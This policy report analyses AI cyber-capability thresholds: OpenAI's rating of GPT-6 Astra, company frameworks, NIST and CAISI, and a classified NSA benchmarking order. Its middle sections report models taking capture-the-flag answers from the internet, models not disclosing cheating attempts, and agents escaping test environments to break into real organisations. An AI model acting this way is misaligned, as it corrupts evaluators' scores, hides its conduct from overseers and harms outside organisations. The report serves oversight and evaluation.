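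OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data contained some of the answers. When asked to exploit a flaw from 2023, the model failed and instead exploited a different one, from 2024, that it recalled from training. So the company built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these too, and that it found and used two zero-days during the test. This is good evidence for the developers' claim that they can move quickly, because the flaws in the test were at most three months old.

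Irregular, a private security laboratory, ran its own tests. The table shows its results alongside two of OpenAI's.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code, best of four trials | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Exploit software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
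| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Average success rate over all attempts | 59% | 27% |

The last two rows come from the same test, scored in two ways.

The tests closest to the wording of the Critical threshold used real products. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system, some standard tools and a goal. Up to 64 copies of the model could work on parts of the problem at once. The experts monitored safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the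 attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The operating system attack took 12 hours and let Astra turn an ordinary account into one with full control of the machine.

These results are striking, but they don't clearly meet the threshold as written. OpenAI's account describes two expert-led targets, while the threshold requires "many". Irregular found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges in FrontierCyber remained unsolved, and that Astra solved none of the seven in the top category, "Elite". The same evidence could have supported a respectable argument for rating Astra High. OpenAI took the stricter reading, perhaps because, as it notes, tests show only the minimum that a model can do.

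Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted the stored model and monitored all its tool use inside the company. OpenAI also trained the model to resist misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of one set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to extend this to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme. Everyone else got Astra with tighter limits two days after OpenAI announced the rating.

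### Conflict of interest

A developer that rates its own model as dangerous delays its sales, so critics expect developers to give their models low danger ratings. OpenAI's handling of Astra is a counterexample. OpenAI chose its highest tier on evidence that could have supported a lower one, told the public before it was sure, and stopped some training at what it describes as great cost.

But a high rating costs a company less if the company also decides when its safeguards are good enough to sell the model anyway. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership also judged whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient, partly on the basis of an internal report that the public can't see. OpenAI has decent reasons for the secrecy, since the details would help attackers. Still, outsiders can check the rating against published results far more easily than they can check the decision to release,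 which most of the money depends on.

Developers can reply that they have asked for outside scrutiny, which a company would be unlikely to do if it wanted the final say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic calls for a legal duty to test powerful models for risks including cyberattack, publish the findings and submit to independent evaluation. The duty would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, at companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

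Anthropic's own policy requires less of the company in the meantime. The policy describes outside reviewers who have no financial stake in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements with it. But it requires their review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, requests it, or when a Risk Report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. A model that was dangerous only because of its cyber abilities wouldn't meet the second condition.

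### Vague thresholds

Astra's rating depended partly on how OpenAI interpreted vague words such as "many" and "hardened". This time its interpretation led to a cautious decision, but the same words would equally support the opposite decision next time.

OpenAI is more exact about biology. The same system card gives an indicative threshold for each biology test, but no comparable figures for the cyber tests. One biology threshold is 31% on a set of virology questions, roughly the score that only one expert in five would beat. The company still uses judgement, but a reader can see that Astra passed three of the four thresholds for the High tier.

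Developers argue that fixed tests do harm. When Anthropic loosened its testing rules in 2024, it said that a test chosen in advance may miss a new danger or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. OpenAI's capture-the-flag test lasted only a short time, which supports this argument.

That is a good reason not to write a benchmark into a threshold, but it doesn't justify leaving "many" undefined. A threshold could require, for example, that a model break into three of five widely used products, all in their current release versions, within a set number of hours and a set computing budget. The products could change every year. Details such as the time limit would affect the result. With a limit of 24 hours, Astra would have passed on the operating system and failed on the browser.

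### Tiers that don't match

OpenAI and Microsoft both use the label High, but they define the threshold differently and use different tests for it. The Forum's table lists nine benchmarks that its members cite. Seven appear under only one company, and none appears under every company. The only one that OpenAI and Anthropic share is SWE-bench Verified, which doesn't test the ability to carry out attacks. OpenAI also has two sets of tiers of its own, because its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines tiers for cyber offence in addition to the two in the Preparedness Framework.

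The companies have started to build common measures, but only for the narrower problem of rating jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic and its partners in the Mythos programme have drafted a rating scale, and OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common system. Under Anthropic's draft, according to SecurityBrief UK, a jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software, would have been very serious before the flaw became public but would not count today, because ordinary scanners can find the flaw.

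Measuring danger against what is already available makes sense for a jailbreak, but in a capability tier it can let one company's release loosen the standard for another. Some frameworks already define tiers this way. A model meets Amazon's threshold, for example, only if it gives help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If another company releases a powerful model to everybody, an equally powerful model from Amazon adds less to what attackers already have and may not cross the threshold.

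### Rules their author can change

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still ruled out training or releasing any model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

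Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unilateral promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all its competitors have strong safety measures that it doesn't yet match. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research, so neither would cover a model whose main danger was cyberattack.

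Since the policy has no cyber threshold, the change matters here mainly as evidence of how firm a company's promises are. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. It revised version 3.0 four times in its first 134 days. Some changes tightened the policy, such as one that let the Trust request an outside review, but another cut the number of employees entitled to see a completely unredacted Risk Report. Anthropic also rewrote the policy eleven days after the Forum's report came out, so the report's table quotes a cyber threshold for Anthropic that isn't in the current policy.

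Anthropic says the danger depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic admits that this hasn't happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it sees fit, but it always had that freedom, and the old promise was meant to limit it.

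The explanation is plausible, and it weakens the case for having developers write the standard. If competition makes it unsafe for a company to bind itself, a rule that holds under pressure has to cover its competitors too, and no single developer can write one. Anthropic draws much the same conclusion in its policy. It says its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is good enough. It also suggests that, in the shorter run, standards bodies and auditors could review those cases under voluntary arrangements.

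## The case for NIST and how it could take part

Anthropic has suggested that standards bodies might review developers' safety cases, and NIST is a fairly natural candidate. It specializes in measurement and does not sell AI models or regulate anyone. Developers have also asked for government help. When Microsoft agreed to let CAISI, NIST's testing centre, examine its models, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that companies could not do "evaluations tied to national security and public safety" on their own, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

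The case for NIST is strongest for standards on how to run tests and report results. It gets weaker as the work moves towards ruling on particular models.

### Checking whether a score means anything

In a capture-the-flag test, the evaluator assumes that a model that submits the right flag has solved the puzzle. In December 2025 CAISI published a check of that assumption against its own past results. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a tool that uses AI to search transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model did during a test. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, the search found three cases in which GPT-5 got its answer from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 did. In one case, NIST reports, GPT-5 used curl, a command for fetching web pages, to find the flag in a published solution. The search found no such cases among the other models, which came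 from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Finding the answers to three of 40 tasks on the internet can add up to 7.5 percentage points to a model's score, which can be enough to put it in the wrong tier. For example, if the threshold is 50%, a model that solves 18 tasks on its own falls below it at 45%, but three more answers from the internet raise its score to 52.5%.

Whether looking things up counts as cheating depends on the threat model. Real attackers can search the web too, but they won't find a walkthrough for an undiscovered flaw. A score that includes looked-up flags therefore overstates what a model could do to a new target, while a total ban on internet access might understate what it could do with public tools. CAISI's staff recommend that evaluators agree on what a model may use in each benchmark, state the rules in the prompt and close loopholes in the tasks. They also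 want evaluators to review transcripts with AI tools and report how they did it, because people can't read every transcript and, as NIST notes, spot checks may miss rare behaviour.

Developers also catch such problems. OpenAI, for example, noticed that GPT-6 Astra was recalling an exploit from its training data. But a developer mostly examines its own models, whereas CAISI applied one search to models from four companies and published the method. The problem has probably become more pressing since. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported that UK AISI had seen cheating attempts from every model it tested for cheating, including Claude Mythos Preview, and that the models didn't reliably disclose it. The two studies counted different things, so they don't establish a trend. Still, a cyber score is hard to trust if nobody has checked the transcripts.

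### How NIST makes a guideline

NIST starts work on guidance when the government directs it to or its staff notice a gap. The staff gather evidence from published research, workshops and their own tests. They publish an "initial public draft" with a list of questions, take comments for about two months, and revise. Sometimes they publish a second draft. The final guidance is voluntary. On some subjects NIST also writes a "zero draft", an early text for formal standards bodies to build on. In 2025 it published an outline of one on AI testing, intended to fit with international standards.

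The guidance on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, is the most relevant example. NIST published the draft on 30 January 2026 for the technical staff who run tests. Its three sections cover choosing an objective and a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST asked commenters which of the best practices in the draft were established and which were only emerging.

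People outside the AI companies replied to NIST's draft. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered research on how reliably AI agents perform, and the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) gave the views of civil rights groups. Both are dated 31 March, the last day for comments.

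However, NIST told commenters on AI 800-2 that it didn't plan to publish their submissions, whereas submissions on the zero draft go on the public record. Some organisations release their own letters, as the software trade association SIIA (2024) did for earlier guidelines on misuse. If a developer doesn't, outsiders can't compare what it asked for with what NIST wrote. NIST could publish the comments at almost no cost.

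The table covers five recent drafts: the texts on benchmarks and uplift trials, NIST's misuse *Guidelines* (2024), a general evaluation framework in NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and a set of terms for attacks on AI systems that NIST (2026) released in November.

| Draft | Published | Comment deadline | Days for comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk, second draft | January 2025 | 15 March 2025 | About 60 |
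| Benchmark evaluations | 30 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | 60 |
| General evaluation framework | 7 August 2026 | 6 October 2026 | 60 |
| Terms for attacks on AI systems | 9 November 2026 | 18 December 2026 | 39 |
| Uplift trials | 24 November 2026 | 22 February 2027 | 90 |

Comment periods are short compared with the time NIST takes to finish its guidance. The misuse guidelines first appeared in July 2024, and NIST's list of the centre's work doesn't appear to include a final version. It doesn't appear to include a final version of the benchmark guidance either, and by early December more than eight months had passed since comments on that draft closed. If the uplift draft moves no faster, it will still be a draft in late October 2027. Anthropic expects many developers to have Mythos-class models by June of that year.

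Victoria Pillitteri, who manages a security engineering group at NIST, has acknowledged that the agency's standards can't keep pace with a technology like AI, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*. She said in May that the administration wanted speed, and that her team would issue a series of draft AI security guides and finish them by 2027.

How much the time NIST takes to finalize a document matters depends on what the document contains. A rule that testers must report the number of attempts would still be useful after models have solved every task in Cybench, but a list of approved benchmarks would be out of date before NIST finished reviewing public comments. Drafts also get used before they are final. A July best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, already refers readers to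 AI 800-2 for advice on testing agents.

### What CAISSI's agreements cover

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer hands it over. The centre announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

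These agreements give the centre good access. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reports that government evaluators can test models before and after release. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a task force, and some testing can take place in classified settings. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

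But the agreements seem to oblige the companies to do very little. Published accounts mention no duty to submit every model, wait for the results or act on them, so a developer could apparently release a model immediately after an unfavourable finding. NIST spoke of "voluntary product improvements". *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes federal testing as voluntary and meant to evaluate models, not restrict them.

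NIST didn't publish its test criteria with the May agreements either. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that CAISSI would have to "define, and publish, what it's testing for". This gap is serious because open methods are the best argument for NIST. Anyone can read its benchmark guidance, but outsiders know more about how OpenAI tested Astra than about how CAISSI tests unreleased American models.

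### Political direction

The Commerce Department took even the announcement of the May agreements off the web within a week. Washington Technology cites a Washington Post report that the reason was sensitivities inside the White House.

The centre's leadership has been just as unsettled. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce Secretary in August that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, had been forced out in April after four days in charge. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026). The reported order to stop publishing test findings came in June, between the two departures. The Wall Street Journal described it as a pause while officials put Executive Order 14409 into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.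 Khanna also objected that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda in Chinese models.

Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, praised an instruction to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's AI risk framework. He wanted the agency to concentrate on "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement. The White House sees itself as taking politics out of NIST, but the instruction was itself political, and a future administration could order the references restored.

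Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the American system for vetting models has little influence over real outcomes, which is hard to dispute for the spring and summer of 2026. But NIST continued its work on methods, publishing its evaluation framework in August and the uplift draft in November. Political pressure has mostly affected who runs the centre and what it may publish about particular models, with less visible effect on NIST's advice about how to measure. So NIST looks like a reasonable choice to write a test method, but a much riskier one to decide which tier an American company's product belongs in.

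### What the work would cost

CAISI is a very small part of NIST. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) says that Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion last year, including $10 million, about half of one percent, for the centre. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts the centre's budget at about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund spread over two years.

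IFP estimated what the centre would need to do the work that the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. A "limited" version would cost $26 million a year. It could run core tests on new American and foreign models, including tests of cyber capability, and write baseline standards. An "equipped" version that could do everything in the plan would cost $84 million:

| Work | Millions of dollars a year |
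|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, contact with industry | 10.2 |
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About 32 |

The president's fiscal 2027 budget requested $27 million for the centre, close to the cost of the limited version, but officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos. IFP also points to NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would use about 9% of that flexible money. NIST could therefore pay for a fully equipped centre if its leaders and the officials above them were willing to cut other research.

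IFP also makes a riskier suggestion, a NIST Foundation through which companies and charities could support the centre's fellowships and partnerships. A bill called the EPIC Act would create it. IFP says the core work would still need public money. This matters because a centre that depended on donations from the firms it tests would lose some of the independence that makes it attractive as a tester.

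The estimate is probably too low for cyber. IFP assumes that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, which frees the people who build them for other work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's experience suggests that a cyber test may last only months, so CAISI would need people building new ones continuously. IFP budgets about $350,000 a year for a technical employee, including overhead, so ten more would add $3.5 million a year. Hiring them may be harder than funding them. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI could use more resources but also, according to FedScoop, that such experts could easily earn more in the private sector.

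### Five routes

NIST could take part in a cyber evaluation standard in at least five ways. The time estimates below are based on NIST's recent record, and the costs are based on IFP's figures where these apply.

| Route | Authority | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and reporting rules | Existing mandate | Within the $26 million budget | Months for a draft, over a year for a final text |
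| Reference tests run by CAISSI | Existing mandate, plus each developer's consent | Up to about $62 million a year | As long as hiring takes, then new tasks every few months |
| Larger part in federal benchmarking | A revised executive order, or an invitation from the agencies in charge | Cleared staff and classified computing | Weeks on paper, longer for clearances |
| Text written with other agencies | Existing mandates | Staff time | A few months |
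| Mandate from Congress | A statute | $84 million to $100 million a year | Unpredictable, then a year or more for rules |

### Definitions and reporting rules

The easiest step for NIST would be to define the terms used to assign a model to a tier and list the facts that must accompany every result. These facts would include the number of attempts, the time and computing budget, the tools and internet access, whether the safeguards were on, and whether anyone checked the transcripts. Companies could cite the definitions and reporting requirements in their frameworks and keep their own thresholds.

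NIST might, for example, define a "hardened" product as the current official release with its standard protections switched on. Under that definition, Astra's first browser attack wouldn't have counted, but the one it adapted to the official release would have. OpenAI drew this distinction voluntarily, but nothing currently requires other developers to do the same.

NIST can't make anyone comply with its rules. A company could cite them and then ignore them, or leave them out of its framework. But the government also buys AI, and CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI at the point of purchase. Without a new statute, federal buyers could refuse to consider a cyber result that wasn't reported in NIST's format. A company that had prepared one report in that format would have little reason to write a different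 kind for everyone else.

### Reference tests

CAISI could also run the same tests under the same conditions on every developer's model. Outsiders could then compare the models directly, even if the companies kept their own tiers.

NIST has started something similar in another field. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen before, so they can't score well by memorising the answers. The programme begins with models that interpret images as well as text.

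Cyber tasks are harder to keep secret responsibly. An unpublished flaw in real software would make an ideal test question, but everyone who used the software would remain exposed while NIST kept the flaw secret. The centre would have to use flaws that became public after a model's training data ended, as OpenAI did for Astra, or pay for new software with flaws planted in it. Both kinds of task would quickly stop being useful as tests.

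Developing and running evaluations accounts for $38.3 million of the $52 million that IFP assigns to particular kinds of work. Adding a proportional share of the other costs brings that to about $62 million a year. This figure covers biological and chemical risks and hidden backdoors, among other things, so a cyber programme alone would cost less. A bigger weakness than the cost is that a developer could decline to take part, or submit a model too late for the result to affect its release.

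### A larger part in federal benchmarking

Executive Order 14409 already sets up a federal test of cyber capability, but NIST only advises on it. As Budd explains, the order puts the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, in charge of the classified benchmarking process and the threshold.

NIST would be most useful on the parts of the process that don't need to be secret. It could write the rules on the number of attempts, the statistics, the checks for cheating and the format of the report. The security agencies could then publish the method while keeping the tasks and the threshold classified, so a developer would at least know how the government had reached its answer.

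The president could arrange this by revising the order, or the three agencies could ask NIST to do it. CAISI is mandated to lead unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also support classified testing, so it would already have some basis for the work. The drawback of a role that depended on the order is that a later order could revoke it. Gizmodo also describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see, and such a role would put NIST in the middle of it.

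### A text written with other agencies

NIST has shown that it can publish faster when it works with other agencies. In October 2026, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, following a summer in which models from several companies escaped from test environments and broke into real organisations.

The document contains ten voluntary practices, grouped into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under these practices, developers should give an agent only the access it needs for its task, restrict its network connections to an approved list where possible, and build a way to stop it quickly. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit any mistake in the setup. They should also notify the government of incidents and work with independent auditors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber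 controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance so far on securing test environments.

Its definitions are more precise than those in most company frameworks. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. The term therefore covers a model that escapes from a test and breaks into a company's network without being told to, but not one that breaks into the same network because a criminal told it to.

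The document therefore covers a different danger from the deliberate misuse that most cyber tiers address. It sets no capability threshold, ties no restrictions to capability levels, and leaves a common scale for incident severity to future work.

The agencies released the text as version 1.0, not as a draft for comment, within months of the incidents. NIST's ordinary process took longer to produce much less. The joint practices were already out when NIST published a report of the discussion at its workshop on AI incidents. According to that report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST held the workshop on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, and published the report on 2 November, 172 days later.

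The faster route skips public comment, which is one of the main reasons to involve NIST. NIST's history with the NSA in cryptography is another reason for an open process when the two agencies write something together. Skipping comment seems reasonable for advice on incidents, because most of it is sound engineering and developers can ignore what doesn't fit. But a threshold that could keep a product off the market would need a proper comment period.

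### A mandate from Congress

A statute could give CAISSI a permanent role that a Commerce Secretary couldn't end through a reorganisation. On 13 October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked for much of what such a law might contain, though in a letter to the White House rather than a bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* says they want NIST and CAISSI to speed up work on AI safety and security standards, with enough money and expertise to keep pace with new models. They also want CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, alongside qualified private testers.

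In a passage Johnson quotes, the senators ask for "technically grounded and measurable standards". If taken seriously, this request would rule out a threshold such as "significant uplift" unless it came with a way to measure it. Cantwell had set out principles for legislation a week earlier, as Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported.

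Other groups want rules that companies have to obey. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others asked for the government, "not AI companies", to set mandatory and enforceable standards. NIST would be an awkward choice for that job. Companies probably share unreleased models with it partly because it can't punish them, and they might share less if it could. Congress could avoid this problem by having NIST write the test method and another agency enforce a threshold.

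One of the most detailed plans for a congressional mandate comes from a developer, OpenAI, which published a blueprint for federal law on 2 June 2026. On 18 June, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology published a provision-by-provision markup of it, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). In the text Khan annotates, OpenAI proposes that Congress make CAISSI permanent and, once it has the capacity, require it to evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISSI could recommend changes but couldn't block a model. If it missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

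Khan points out that this rule is weakest when CAISSI is busiest. If five developers each submitted six models a year, and each evaluation took one team 30 days, the work would take 900 team-days, requiring at least two and a half teams working all year without a break. With two teams, about a fifth of the models would go out untested. Khan suggests a limited extension when CAISSI runs late, instead of automatic permission. By Khan's reading, the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, implies about $100 million a year for the centre. Khan expects scarce experts and classified computing to strain that budget more than the cost of running the tests.

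Khan's more fundamental objection is that CAISSI would depend on the firms it measures. Developers have most of the access, up-to-date methods and expertise that the centre needs to test a leading model. Under the blueprint, CAISSI would develop its methods together with developers, who would shape much of the content, and it would rely on their figures for some measurements. "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks," Khan writes, "is, in effect, an industry regime." Hiring makes this dependence worse, because many of the best candidates have worked for the developers and may want to go back.

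The objection applies to NIST's existing work too. Its benchmark guidance draws on CAISI's experience with leading AI companies, and NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments on the guidance, so outsiders can't check whether the companies' influence was benign.

Some of the dependence on developers is easier to manage for cyber capabilities than for the measure that worries Khan most, progress towards AI that speeds up its own development. An exploit either works on a given product or doesn't, and a security firm with no ties to the developer can test it. It is harder to check whether a developer has helped CAISI get the most out of its model, or whether it argued for a threshold because its next product would fall below it.

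Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and leaving the final wording to the public body. Congress could write these three conditions into a mandate for CAISSI, along with a duty to publish every comment a developer submits on a draft. Congress could also do without private assessors at first. Khan argues that with only about five leading developers, government staff could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker than building a new industry of certified testers and would avoid having companies pay their own assessors.

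## The case for a classified threshold set by security agencies

Section 3 of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created the only test of cyber capability that the US government has ordered. The test is classified, and the head of an intelligence agency sets its threshold. Khan, by contrast, wants CAISSI to publish its methods.

### What Section 3 says

The section gave the Treasury Secretary, the NSA's director and the head of CISA 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy in the White House), the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Secretary acting through NIST's director.

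Paragraph (a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the order does not define that term. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a developer might never learn how its model scored.

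The paragraph then says that the NSA's director makes "such a determination", which is ambiguous. The threshold is the only thing the paragraph has required anyone to determine, so on the plainest reading the director sets it. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reads the phrase as a power to decide which models exceed the threshold. In the next paragraph, developers ask "the Federal Government" whether a model qualifies, but no official is named. The director may well both set the threshold and decide which models exceed it.

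NIST no longer has a role at this step. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA, and may also consult others, but only from the Defense Department. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, highlights the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body like NIST.

| Task | Who does it | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Design the classified benchmarking process | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
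| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA's director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, others from the Defense Department |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with developers | National Cyber Director, science adviser, NIST |
| Choose the trusted partners | Developers and the federal government | Nobody named |

Under the voluntary process in paragraph (b), a developer can ask whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". David Sacks, who had opposed the 90 days in an earlier draft, said that 30 days would let companies comply without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). That may be optimistic, because the order doesn't limit how long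 a model can then stay with the partners before its public release.

The government must protect the information it receives, with rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

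The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners can repair their systems before everyone else, so a place on the list is valuable. Anthropic published a criterion for Project Glasswing, but the order states only the purpose of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical administration that secretly grants early access to one political party's national committee and not the other's. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have no list or rule to check if it did.

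Under paragraph (c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. This restricts the government less than it seems to. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president couldn't have created such a scheme without a statute, and the order cites none. The paragraph also doesn't affect agencies' existing powers under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, notes that it doesn't address export controls, and that a model designated for its cyber capabilities would be a strong candidate for them. The administration used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the signing.

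A developer that disagrees with a designation can't sue under the order, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in a post that Breaking Defense quoted, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is right about released models, which the NSA can test like any other customer. But the agency needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so a developer that declines the program also avoids the label, at least until launch.

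### What is known about the framework

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework was finished but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House chose not to publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

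The next day more than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House to go over the text. 高 (2026) reports in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it is unclear how final the framework was. The White House gave the details only to the companies that attended. Five Democratic senators had already written to ask for the criteria.

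The one detail that did come out is that officials told the companies the testing would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026), the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open-source AI. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the order's purpose, because early testing is most valuable for open-weight models. A company can switch off or restrict a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

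The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies' role had grown. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported on 4 October that the president had put Clayton, who oversees the agencies, in charge of the White House task force on AI.

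The government doesn't appear to have publicly named any covered frontier model. GPT-6 Astra would be an obvious candidate, since OpenAI put it in its own top cyber tier the month the framework was finished. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models", but Defense One noted that his remarks didn't show that the programme was running or that any company had handed over an unreleased model. "Access" could also mean that the NSA uses a model as a customer, or tests it on classified networks.

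In a more dramatic account published on 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but names neither the models nor a source. Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 might account for most of the "several". If there are others, the system is much less voluntary in practice than under its written terms.

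The GPT-5.6 case is better documented. In late June the government asked OpenAI to limit the release, and on 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The government was therefore already deciding on a release before the deadline for setting a threshold, and without one in place.

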